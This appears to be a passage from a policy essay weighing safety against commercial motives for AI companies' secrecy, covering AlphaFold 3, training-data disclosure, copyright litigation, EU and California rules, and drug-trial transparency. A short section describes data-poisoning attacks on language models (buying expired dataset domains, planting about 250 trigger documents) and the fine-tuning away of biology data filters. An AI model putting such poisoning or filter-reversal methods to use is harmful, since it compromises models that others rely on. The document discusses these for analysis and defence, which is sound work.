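DeepMind's safety assessment was fairly detailed. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes consulting more than 50 experts and concludes that the model did not materially increase risk compared with similar tools already available. DeepMind planned to block a small number of viral proteins on the website, but mainly as an experiment for more dangerous future models.

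Kohli, a vice president at DeepMind, openly gave a commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024) quotes him as saying that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student who works on proteins, could find no statement in which DeepMind gave biosecurity as a reason for the limits.

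The suggestion that safety was involved came mostly from *Nature*. In her statement in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024), Skipper described how the journal generally decides such cases, but did not say that biosecurity was the reason for this decision. Kahn also mentions the restricted access just after Jumper's remarks about bioweapons, so a reader could easily take the restriction for a safety measure.

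DeepMind did not use safety as a pretext here, because it did not offer safety as its reason. The case is close to a real example of the counterfactual, since the company believed the model was safe to release and still withheld the code to protect a business. However, Griffin and colleagues did not discuss releasing the code or weights, which would have let users avoid the block on viral proteins. DeepMind might have judged that riskier than offering the model through a website.

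In September 2023, DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense, which helps researchers study rare genetic diseases, but said it was withholding parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Johnson argues that *Nature* should have demanded a similar release of AlphaFold 3 if biosecurity had been the concern.

Scientists objected within hours of the paper's publication. In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that they could not test the paper's claims and that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After more than 500 people signed, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter eventually had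 over 1,000 signatures.

DeepMind kept its promise on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). The timing fits a commercial motive better than a safety one, because a petition can make secrecy more damaging to a company's reputation without making the model less dangerous. The terms of release also protected Isomorphic, since academics could study the model but drug companies could not use it for their own work.

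DeepMind later loosened the terms for the code but not for the weights. According to a June 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* instructions, the code's licence permits commercial use, but people who want the weights must still apply, and DeepMind decides at its "sole discretion". Vetting applicants could serve safety as well as profit, so this restriction alone does not show DeepMind's motive.

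Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. If so, the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 may have been a compromise between people at the company who wanted to share it and people who wanted to make money from it.

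Isomorphic has been more secretive about its newer system, IsoDDE, which it announced in February 2026. The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal how the system worked. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* mentions drug deals potentially worth billions of pounds, but no safety reason for the secrecy.

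## Secrecy about training data: safety practice or protection from copyright suits

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving technical details, including the exact training data, out of its GPT-4 report. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their training data secret, because others hold the copyright to many of the books, articles and pictures in it and can sue if they find out their work was used.

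### Five levels of detail

A company can disclose its training data at five levels of detail. It can name broad categories, such as web pages and licensed archives, or specific sources, such as a particular website or collection of e-books. It can list the individual works, such as each book by title. It can explain the rules it used to filter data out, or it can release the data itself.

An attacker learns nothing from hearing that a model was trained on web pages, licensed material and users' conversations, since most large developers use all three. Rivals and copyright lawyers also learn very little, which is probably why companies readily disclose these broad categories.

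### Poisoning and personal information

One safety reason for hiding sources is the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that a company will later use for training. A poisoned model might behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then write insecure code. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how a published list of sources could help an attacker. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domain names in those addresses had expired. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in a popular dataset.

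But an attacker can poison a model without a list of its training sources. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. Anyone can put 250 pages on the web and hope that a company's crawler, the program that collects pages for training, picks them up. Attackers can also guess the biggest sources, such as Wikipedia. Disclosure is riskier for obscure sites that somebody could buy or take over, but a company could leave those out and still name the large ones.

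Personal information is a better reason to withhold the data itself. Web pages contain people's addresses and medical histories, and a copy can remain after the page is deleted. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links, and its makers took it offline. Publishing the dataset had made those images easier to find, but it had also let the researchers discover the problem. A company with a secret dataset could hold similar material without any outsider knowing. AI researchers warned in a court brief that undisclosed data can conceal personal, copyrighted or illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

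However, privacy does not justify hiding everything. The name of a large website reveals nothing about any one person, and neither does a list of published books. A list of works that included private people's posts could reveal something about them.

### Filtering out dangerous material

Some text is dangerous in itself, such as a detailed account of how to make a virus more contagious. Some developers filter such text out before training so that the model never learns it, because anyone with a copy of the weights can train away a model's refusals.

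*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on text about dual-use biology, which could help either a doctor or someone making a weapon. A quick search for technical terms picked out suspicious documents, and a small AI model then decided which of those to remove. Models trained on the filtered text did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered text, but scored poorly on questions meant to indicate knowledge of biological weapons. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books.

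Filtering can't stop a model from using a dangerous paper that someone pastes into the conversation. Its record is also less certain for models that learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dangerous abilities.

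Both teams said publicly what data they had excluded, which showed attackers what to put back. But keeping this secret would have hidden little, because an attacker who wanted a model to understand human viruses could have guessed that they needed to train it on data about them.

Researchers who filter data can therefore safely publish the subject they removed, the filter's general design and cost, the share of documents it removed and the test results. Other labs need this information to copy the safeguard. Publishing the removed documents is much riskier, because they are a ready-made collection of dangerous text. The small AI model that finds them is also risky to publish, since it would work equally well for someone who wanted to collect them. A detailed list of search terms could be an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, if it pointed to the worst methods.

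Filtering methods also have commercial value, because rivals would like to know how a company picks the text that makes its models most capable. A company can reasonably keep its exact rules for filtering text about weapons secret for safety, but safety doesn't explain why it won't describe how it chooses news articles or novels.

### What the copyright cases revealed

In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books, among the training data. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden relied on that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Eleven days later, in its paper on Llama 2, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. That was probably too soon for this lawsuit to explain the change, although other authors had already sued OpenAI in June.

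Internal messages that became public in early 2025 are better evidence of Meta's motive, because employees wrote them for each other and had less reason to present Meta's conduct favourably than they would in a public statement. Employees had discussed downloading books from LibGen, a large pirate library, and some were uneasy about it. One email listed precautions for using LibGen to train Llama 3, including removing files clearly marked as stolen and not disclosing that Meta had used the library. Naming LibGen would not have helped anyone misuse Llama, so safety is a poor explanation for keeping its use secret.

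In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. He said the authors had failed to show that Llama harmed the market for their books, but that such copying would be illegal in many circumstances. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors now in the case have asked him for permission to appeal.

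OpenAI had disclosed less than Meta. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the sizes of two collections, Books1 and Books2, but didn't identify the books in them. Authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 estimated from the sizes that Books2 contained about 294,000 titles, and alleged that only pirate libraries offered that many.

OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022, before the lawsuits. It first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, but later argued that its reasons were confidential communications with its lawyers. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up that confidentiality by changing its position, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal. The order decided only which documents the authors could read, so their suspicion that OpenAI deleted the books to hide them remains an allegation.

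In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a suit against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million such copies. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

The authors who sued Anthropic based their original complaint on Books3, then learned about two larger pirate collections from documents in the case. The settlement covered those two collections. This history gives companies a strong financial reason not to name even one source, because a lawsuit over that source can uncover the rest. But the case doesn't show that Anthropic kept any particular source secret for that reason, since no messages like Meta's have settled the question.

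Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind xAI's Grok of pirating their books for training. These claims are the newest and remain untested in court.

### Why disclosure leads to lawsuits

An American court will dismiss a copyright suit unless the author can plausibly allege that the company copied a particular work. The author can normally demand the company's internal documents only if the suit survives. An author who merely suspects copying may never reach that stage, but finding the book in a named dataset can make the allegation plausible.

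US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, the minimum would be $360 million and the maximum $72 billion. Publishing a list of works therefore exposes a company to much more legal risk than publishing a list of broad categories.

Authors face a similar problem in Europe. They must prove that a company used their content and infringed their rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

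OpenAI's copyright counsel argued before California lawmakers against requiring the company to tell copyright holders whether their works are in its data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The counsel pointed to OpenAI's agreements with news organizations. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to give them a list of materials.

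A company that fears lawsuits isn't necessarily hiding something illegal. It may believe that its training is fair use, as two judges found in June 2025, and still want to avoid the cost of proving it. But if authors can't find out whether a company copied their books, the company, rather than a court, in effect decides whether the copying was legal.

### The EU's training summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different levels of detail for different kinds of data.

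Developers must name any public dataset that supplied more than 3% of the public data they used of one type, such as text or images. They must also list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by how much material each supplied. Smaller firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Developers have to say whether they licensed data from copyright holders, but they don't have to name the holders. They give the amount of text only as a very broad range (the middle option is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens) and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. They don't have to list individual works or reveal the mix of sources.

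The Commission justifies these limits as protection for trade secrets and confidential business information, not as protection against misuse. Because of the limits, an author may learn that a company scraped a website but still be unable to prove that it used a particular article. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list, but they don't have to. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, won't check individual works.

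Large developers were slow to comply. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

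The filings can also reveal little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In the space for domain names, OpenAI instead lists kinds of website, such as technical repositories and government resources. On the question of whether it has licensed data from copyright holders, OpenAI left "yes" and "no" unticked and added a third box, "Other".

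The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 received a C and a D+. The summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias received an A+ on both. In August 2026, AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

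The grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, not a regulator's decision. A missing summary also isn't always a sign of secrecy. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, but several of its models are listed as missing a summary. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

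Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that complete summaries of training data would reveal no real trade secrets, because the large developers all collect much the same public data. If so, their lists of websites would be nearly identical and useless to rivals. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. Outsiders can't tell who is right until several companies publish their lists.

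### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers may give the size of the data as a range.

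The law doesn't specify how detailed the answers must be. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI says some of the data may be protected by copyright, but names no dataset, website or owner. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to base their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

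xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property by destroying trade secrets, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out a weakness in the property argument. If filings as general as OpenAI's satisfy the law, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI has also filed a disclosure that names only broad groups of data.

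On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, since further evidence might show that such summaries are of little use to consumers. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also endanger laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices.

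None of xAI's three arguments depends on disclosure being dangerous, so the main legal challenge to publishing information about training data is commercial and constitutional. The lack of a safety argument is only weak evidence that the company sees no danger, because lawyers choose the arguments most likely to persuade a court.

### Which levels the safety argument covers

| Level of detail | Safety reason for secrecy | Legal or commercial reason | Does safety justify withholding it? |
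|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Almost none | Slight | No |
| Named sources | Attackers could take over obscure websites | Lawsuits, and rivals learning what to collect | Only for a few vulnerable sources |
| Lists of works | Private people's posts could identify them | Damages for each work | Only for private people's material |
| Filtering rules | Exact rules could help someone collect dangerous text | Rivals could copy the choice of high-quality data | Only for the exact rules on dangerous subjects |
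| The data itself | Dangerous text and personal information | Republishing others' works, and the cost of collecting them | Often, though not for harmless datasets |

Safety is therefore a reason to withhold most of what a company would reveal by releasing a large web dataset, but very little of what the EU and California ask companies to disclose. Lawsuits and competition explain much better why a company would refuse to name the main websites or book collections it trained on.

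A company could also let authors enter a title and learn only whether that book was in its training data, without publishing a full list. The website for the Anthropic settlement already lets authors search for their books among the works the settlement covers. A similar search of published books in a company's training data would not expose private posts or help anyone make a weapon, but it would tell authors whether they had grounds to sue.

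## Pharmaceutical trial data: confidentiality and the campaign for disclosure

Nobody can yet measure what would happen if AI companies had to publish most of what they withhold, but drug companies have been through a similar dispute. For decades they kept detailed clinical trial results confidential, saying this protected patients as well as trade secrets. Journals, lawmakers and courts have since made them disclose much more, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

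### What the companies kept confidential

A trial starts with a *protocol*, which sets out how many patients will take part, what treatment they will get and which outcome will be used to judge whether the drug works. Doctors record each patient's progress on case report forms, and these *patient-level data* can fill tens of thousands of pages. The company then writes a *clinical study report*, its full account of the trial. The report runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results.

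Most doctors saw only a short journal article. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that IQWiG, a German institute that assesses drugs, checked study reports, public registry entries and journal articles for 12 basic items, such as the main outcome and the side effects. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, the registry entries on 51% and the journal articles on 46%.

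Companies submitted study reports to regulators, which promised to keep any trade secrets in them confidential. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained that even test data on safety and effectiveness fell outside the Freedom of Information Act.

The companies had three main reasons for confidentiality. A study report could show a rival how to design a trial that regulators would accept. Patients' records contain medical histories, and someone might recognize a person with a rare disease even without a name. Outsiders might also publish misleading analyses that frightened patients into giving up a useful medicine. This last danger is real, because a large dataset contains many chance patterns. If an analyst compares a drug with a placebo on 100 symptoms that the drug doesn't affect,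 about five will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

### What journals left out about antidepressants

The best-known measurement of the harm done by selective publication is *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues. To get a drug approved, companies have to report all their later-stage trials to the FDA. The agency sees the protocols before the trials begin, so a company can't easily hide a failed trial from it or change a trial's main outcome afterwards. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

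| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Article gave a positive result | Article gave a negative or questionable result | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. The FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the articles made them look 32% more effective on average, and up to 69% more effective, than that data did.

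The study couldn't establish whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 23 of the 32 trials without an article of their own appeared in papers that combined several trials. But those papers gave the individual result on the original question, whether the drug worked better than placebo, for only 22% of the trials published only in this way.

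### Study 329

Study 329 shows how a company can publish a trial and still mislead readers about its results. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), gave 275 depressed adolescents the antidepressant paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective". *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) recounts that an FDA reviewer called the study a failed trial in 2002. That year, doctors in the United States wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, although the FDA had never approved the drug for them.

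New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and GSK agreed that year to put details of its trials online. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed one of the company's paroxetine trials in *Restoring Study 329*. Scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was well short of the 4 points the protocol set as meaningful, and could easily have been due to chance. The original article had reported significant benefits only on four measures that were not in the protocol. GSK said its researchers had added these measures in a plan written before they knew which patients had received which drug, but it never produced the plan, despite repeated requests.

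On effectiveness, the new analysis agreed completely with the company's study report. In this case the company had produced the kind of misleading analysis that companies feared from outsiders, and detecting it required comparing the article with the confidential documents.

The harms were harder to check, because the company had recorded suicidal events under the label "emotional lability". GSK eventually let Le Noury and colleagues see all 77,000 pages of case report forms, but only through a remote desktop so slow to use that in practice one person had to do the work. They read the forms of 93 patients, nearly all of whom had left the trial early. In the paroxetine group alone, they found 23 harmful events missing from the company's lists, 12 of them psychiatric. Those 93 patients were not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how many events were missing overall.

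Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that some of them had already doubted the original article, so they classified the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken and made their data available to others. GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' honest views. In 2012 the company had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal attached a warning to the article in 2025 but had not retracted it by April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

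### Four and a half years for the Tamiflu reports

Governments spent heavily on Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, in case of a pandemic. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before 2009. Health agencies said the drug would prevent complications, a claim based largely on Roche's 2003 analysis of ten trials. The FDA knew of the same trials but had concluded that they didn't show this, and it required Roche to say so on the label.

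In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that most of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the data. That December Roche promised to release "full study reports" within days. It provided about 3,200 pages, only part of what it had promised. Doshi and colleagues, who were among the reviewers, collected the company's explanations.

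| Date | Roche's reason for not providing the data |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was already doing a similar analysis |
| December 2009 | The reviewers wouldn't sign a confidentiality agreement |
| August 2010 | Patient confidentiality, intellectual property, and doubts about the reviewers' independence |
| January 2011 | The reviewers already had all the data they required |
| April 2011 | Assessing such detail was the job of regulators |

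Some of these reasons were sound on their own. But the confidentiality agreement would have required the reviewers to keep even its existence secret, and Roche never explained why it couldn't remove patients' details. The last reason depended on regulators having the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, told the reviewers that it lacked the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

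In 2013 Roche agreed to release its study reports on Tamiflu. The reviewers published their findings the following April, after what *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Torjesen, 2014) called a four and a half year battle. For their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), they had 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and people who took it in advance were less likely to fall ill with flu. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions, and it caused vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. By the time the review was published, England had spent more than £500 million on stockpiles of the two drugs. In 2017 the World Health Organization downgraded Tamiflu on its list of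 essential medicines.

Critics of the review objected that it counted everyone who took the drug, including people who turned out not to have flu. The objection is reasonable, since an antiviral can't help someone who doesn't have the virus. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, that found the benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. But the trials relied partly on antibodies to confirm infection, and Jefferson and colleagues found that patients on Tamiflu were less likely to show a rise in antibodies. If the drug affects who counts as infected, comparing only infected patients is not a fair test.

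A different team later reached the same conclusion about hospital admissions. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, combined 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients and found no reduction, though they couldn't rule out a benefit for those at high risk.

### Registration, AllTrials and the leaked memo

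Campaigners first focused on making it harder to hide a trial's existence. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in a public database before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices, and required summary results within a year of a trial's completion.

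In January 2013 a group of doctors, researchers and charities launched AllTrials, a campaign to have every trial registered and its results reported, including old trials of drugs that doctors still prescribed. GSK signed up the next month. Meanwhile, the European Parliament was considering a law that would make study reports public.

That July, someone at a drug company leaked an industry memo about the proposals to *The Guardian*. Richard Bergström, head of the European industry association, had sent it to directors and lawyers at companies including Roche, Pfizer and GSK, according to Pharmafile's *Secret EFPIA memo on data transparency leaked* (2013). The memo described a four-part campaign that would begin by getting patient groups to warn of "the risk to public health by non-scientific re-use of data".

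Bergström told eyeforpharma, a trade publication, that newspapers had misrepresented the memo. He said it sought support for the industry's own plan to share trial data with qualified researchers, and the European and American associations did announce such a plan within days. The memo shows that the companies wanted the public to hear a protective argument from people with no product to sell. It doesn't prove that the argument was a pretext, because it doesn't show that the companies disbelieved the warning. The tactic failed. PharmaTimes' *Patient groups commit to transparency after leaked memo* reported that charities responded by restating their support for disclosure. The European law passed in 2014.

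### The European regulator and the companies' lawsuits

The EMA once refused to give two Danish researchers study reports on anti-obesity drugs because it wanted to protect companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, inspected the documents, found nothing commercially confidential in them and criticized the refusal. In 2010 the agency dropped its presumption of confidentiality, and companies resisted the change for the next decade, as Dyer (2020) describes in *Europe’s drug regulator wins court backing for data transparency policy*.

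AbbVie and InterMune sued the European Medicines Agency in 2013 to stop it from releasing their clinical study reports, but later dropped their cases. In 2014 the agency adopted a policy of publishing study reports without waiting for a request. It suspended most of this work in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023, starting with drugs that contain new active substances.

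PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, arguing that the law should presume whole reports to be confidential. The court's adviser had taken a view closer to theirs, but in January 2020 the judges ruled for the agency. The court's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that a company objecting to disclosure must say, before the agency decides, specifically how disclosure could harm its commercial interests, and that a general claim that someone might misuse the data is not enough.

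The agency applies this burden when it publishes reports. The company submits each report with the passages it wants to remove marked, and justifies each one. The agency accepts or rejects each proposal, starting from the position that most of a clinical report is not commercially confidential. Companies also remove details that could identify patients. Readers must agree not to use the published reports commercially.

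The court ruled against PTC because the company had not identified the sensitive passages. It did not find that disclosure was harmless. It also left the agency free to presume confidentiality, so a less open management could restore some of the old secrecy.

### What changed, and who still doesn't comply

Researchers have compared trials from before and after the American reforms. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials supporting the approval of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study under the same title, adding four newer antidepressants.

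| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric trials that researchers registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Neuropsychiatric trials with results in the public registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Unsuccessful neuropsychiatric trials left unpublished or published misleadingly | 17 of 29 | 1 of 6 |
| Negative antidepressant trials published in line with the FDA's view | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |

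The improvement is large, but neither study shows how much of it is due to the law. Lawsuits and bad publicity were also making it riskier to hide results, and Turner and colleagues accept that much of the change might have happened anyway. There were also few unsuccessful trials. Five of the eight antidepressant trials that companies still did not report properly tested one drug, vilazodone.

Companies have a strong incentive to satisfy the FDA when they want a drug approved, but compliance is worse across all the trials the law covers. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of more than 4,200 trials, and had posted them at all for 64%. Universities did worse than companies, though they usually had less to gain commercially from not posting results, so a missing result can reflect neglect as well as self-interest.

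The FDA can fine a sponsor thousands of dollars for every day that results are late. Turner and colleagues noted that more than $5 billion in potential fines had built up by January 2022, and that the government had not collected them.

Many trials also fall outside the law's scope. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in the American registry in October 2020, but only four of them clearly broke American law. A court ruling that February had extended the duty to report results to older trials, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

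Posting a result doesn't guarantee that it is right, either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials, although readers could at least see both versions.

### Did the feared harms occur?

Limited evidence suggests that disclosing trial reports poses little risk to trade secrets. Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in the reports they received from the EMA, though the agency had removed very little. They were campaigning for disclosure, but the Ombudsman had reached the same conclusion about different reports. Competitors do want these documents. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, one of them made the request that led to PTC's lawsuit. But EU law limits how they can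 use the documents, since a company normally can't rely on another company's trials in its own application until eight years after the original drug's approval. Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosure has made companies less willing to develop drugs.

None of these studies reports a patient being identified from a published report, but none was designed to look for such cases. Le Noury and colleagues worked with individual records from which GSK had removed patients' identities, so the company did not have to keep those records from every outsider to protect patients' privacy.

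The industry's warning about misleading analysis had some basis. In late 2021, after a freedom of information lawsuit, the FDA began releasing documents about Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. One contained a long list of medical conditions for the company to watch for, which people on social media presented as harms the vaccine had caused. Some readers may have refused vaccination as a result, though it is hard to say how many. But experts could answer the false claim by pointing to the same document, while doctors who relied on the 2001 paroxetine article had nothing similar with which to correct it.

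### How far the comparison applies to AI

The drug companies' protective reasons were partly true, but they applied to much less material than the companies withheld. Privacy justified removing names and identifying details, but not hiding a protocol. The risk of bad analyses justified asking outside researchers to publish their analysis plans in advance, as the Cochrane reviewers did. When companies had to justify withholding each passage separately, most of the study report could be published.

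This experience is most relevant to the results of AI safety tests. A developer chooses which tests its system card describes, much as a drug company chose which results to put in a journal article. The drug companies' experience is much less relevant to training methods. The European policy made clinical results public but not manufacturing details, which are closer to a lab's training recipe.

The comparison with drug trials fails for research that could help an attacker. Trial results very rarely help anyone hurt people on purpose. The main danger is that they cause a false scare, which other readers can correct. The details of an unpatched software flaw, however, are an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Trials are also easier to redact. A study report without patients' names still shows whether the drug works, but an exploit without its working steps may be useless to researchers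 who want to check it.

Regulators also held most of the drug data already. The EMA could release its files by changing its own policy, and Turner could measure what journals had left out because the FDA had a list of the trials. AI developers have no general duty to register their experiments before running them or to give an outside agency all the results, though some laws now require them to disclose parts of their safety work. Outsiders therefore have no complete list of a company's tests to compare with those reported in a system card.

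## Criteria for telling principled withholding from pretext

Outsiders don't have a full list of a lab's findings, so they have to judge its secrecy by how it withholds them. Researchers have suggested criteria since at least February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, argued that AI researchers might sometimes need to delay or withhold findings for security reasons. But the paper warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the risk requires, "for instance, when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It said that anyone who adopted new limits on openness should state their reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later co-founders of Anthropic.

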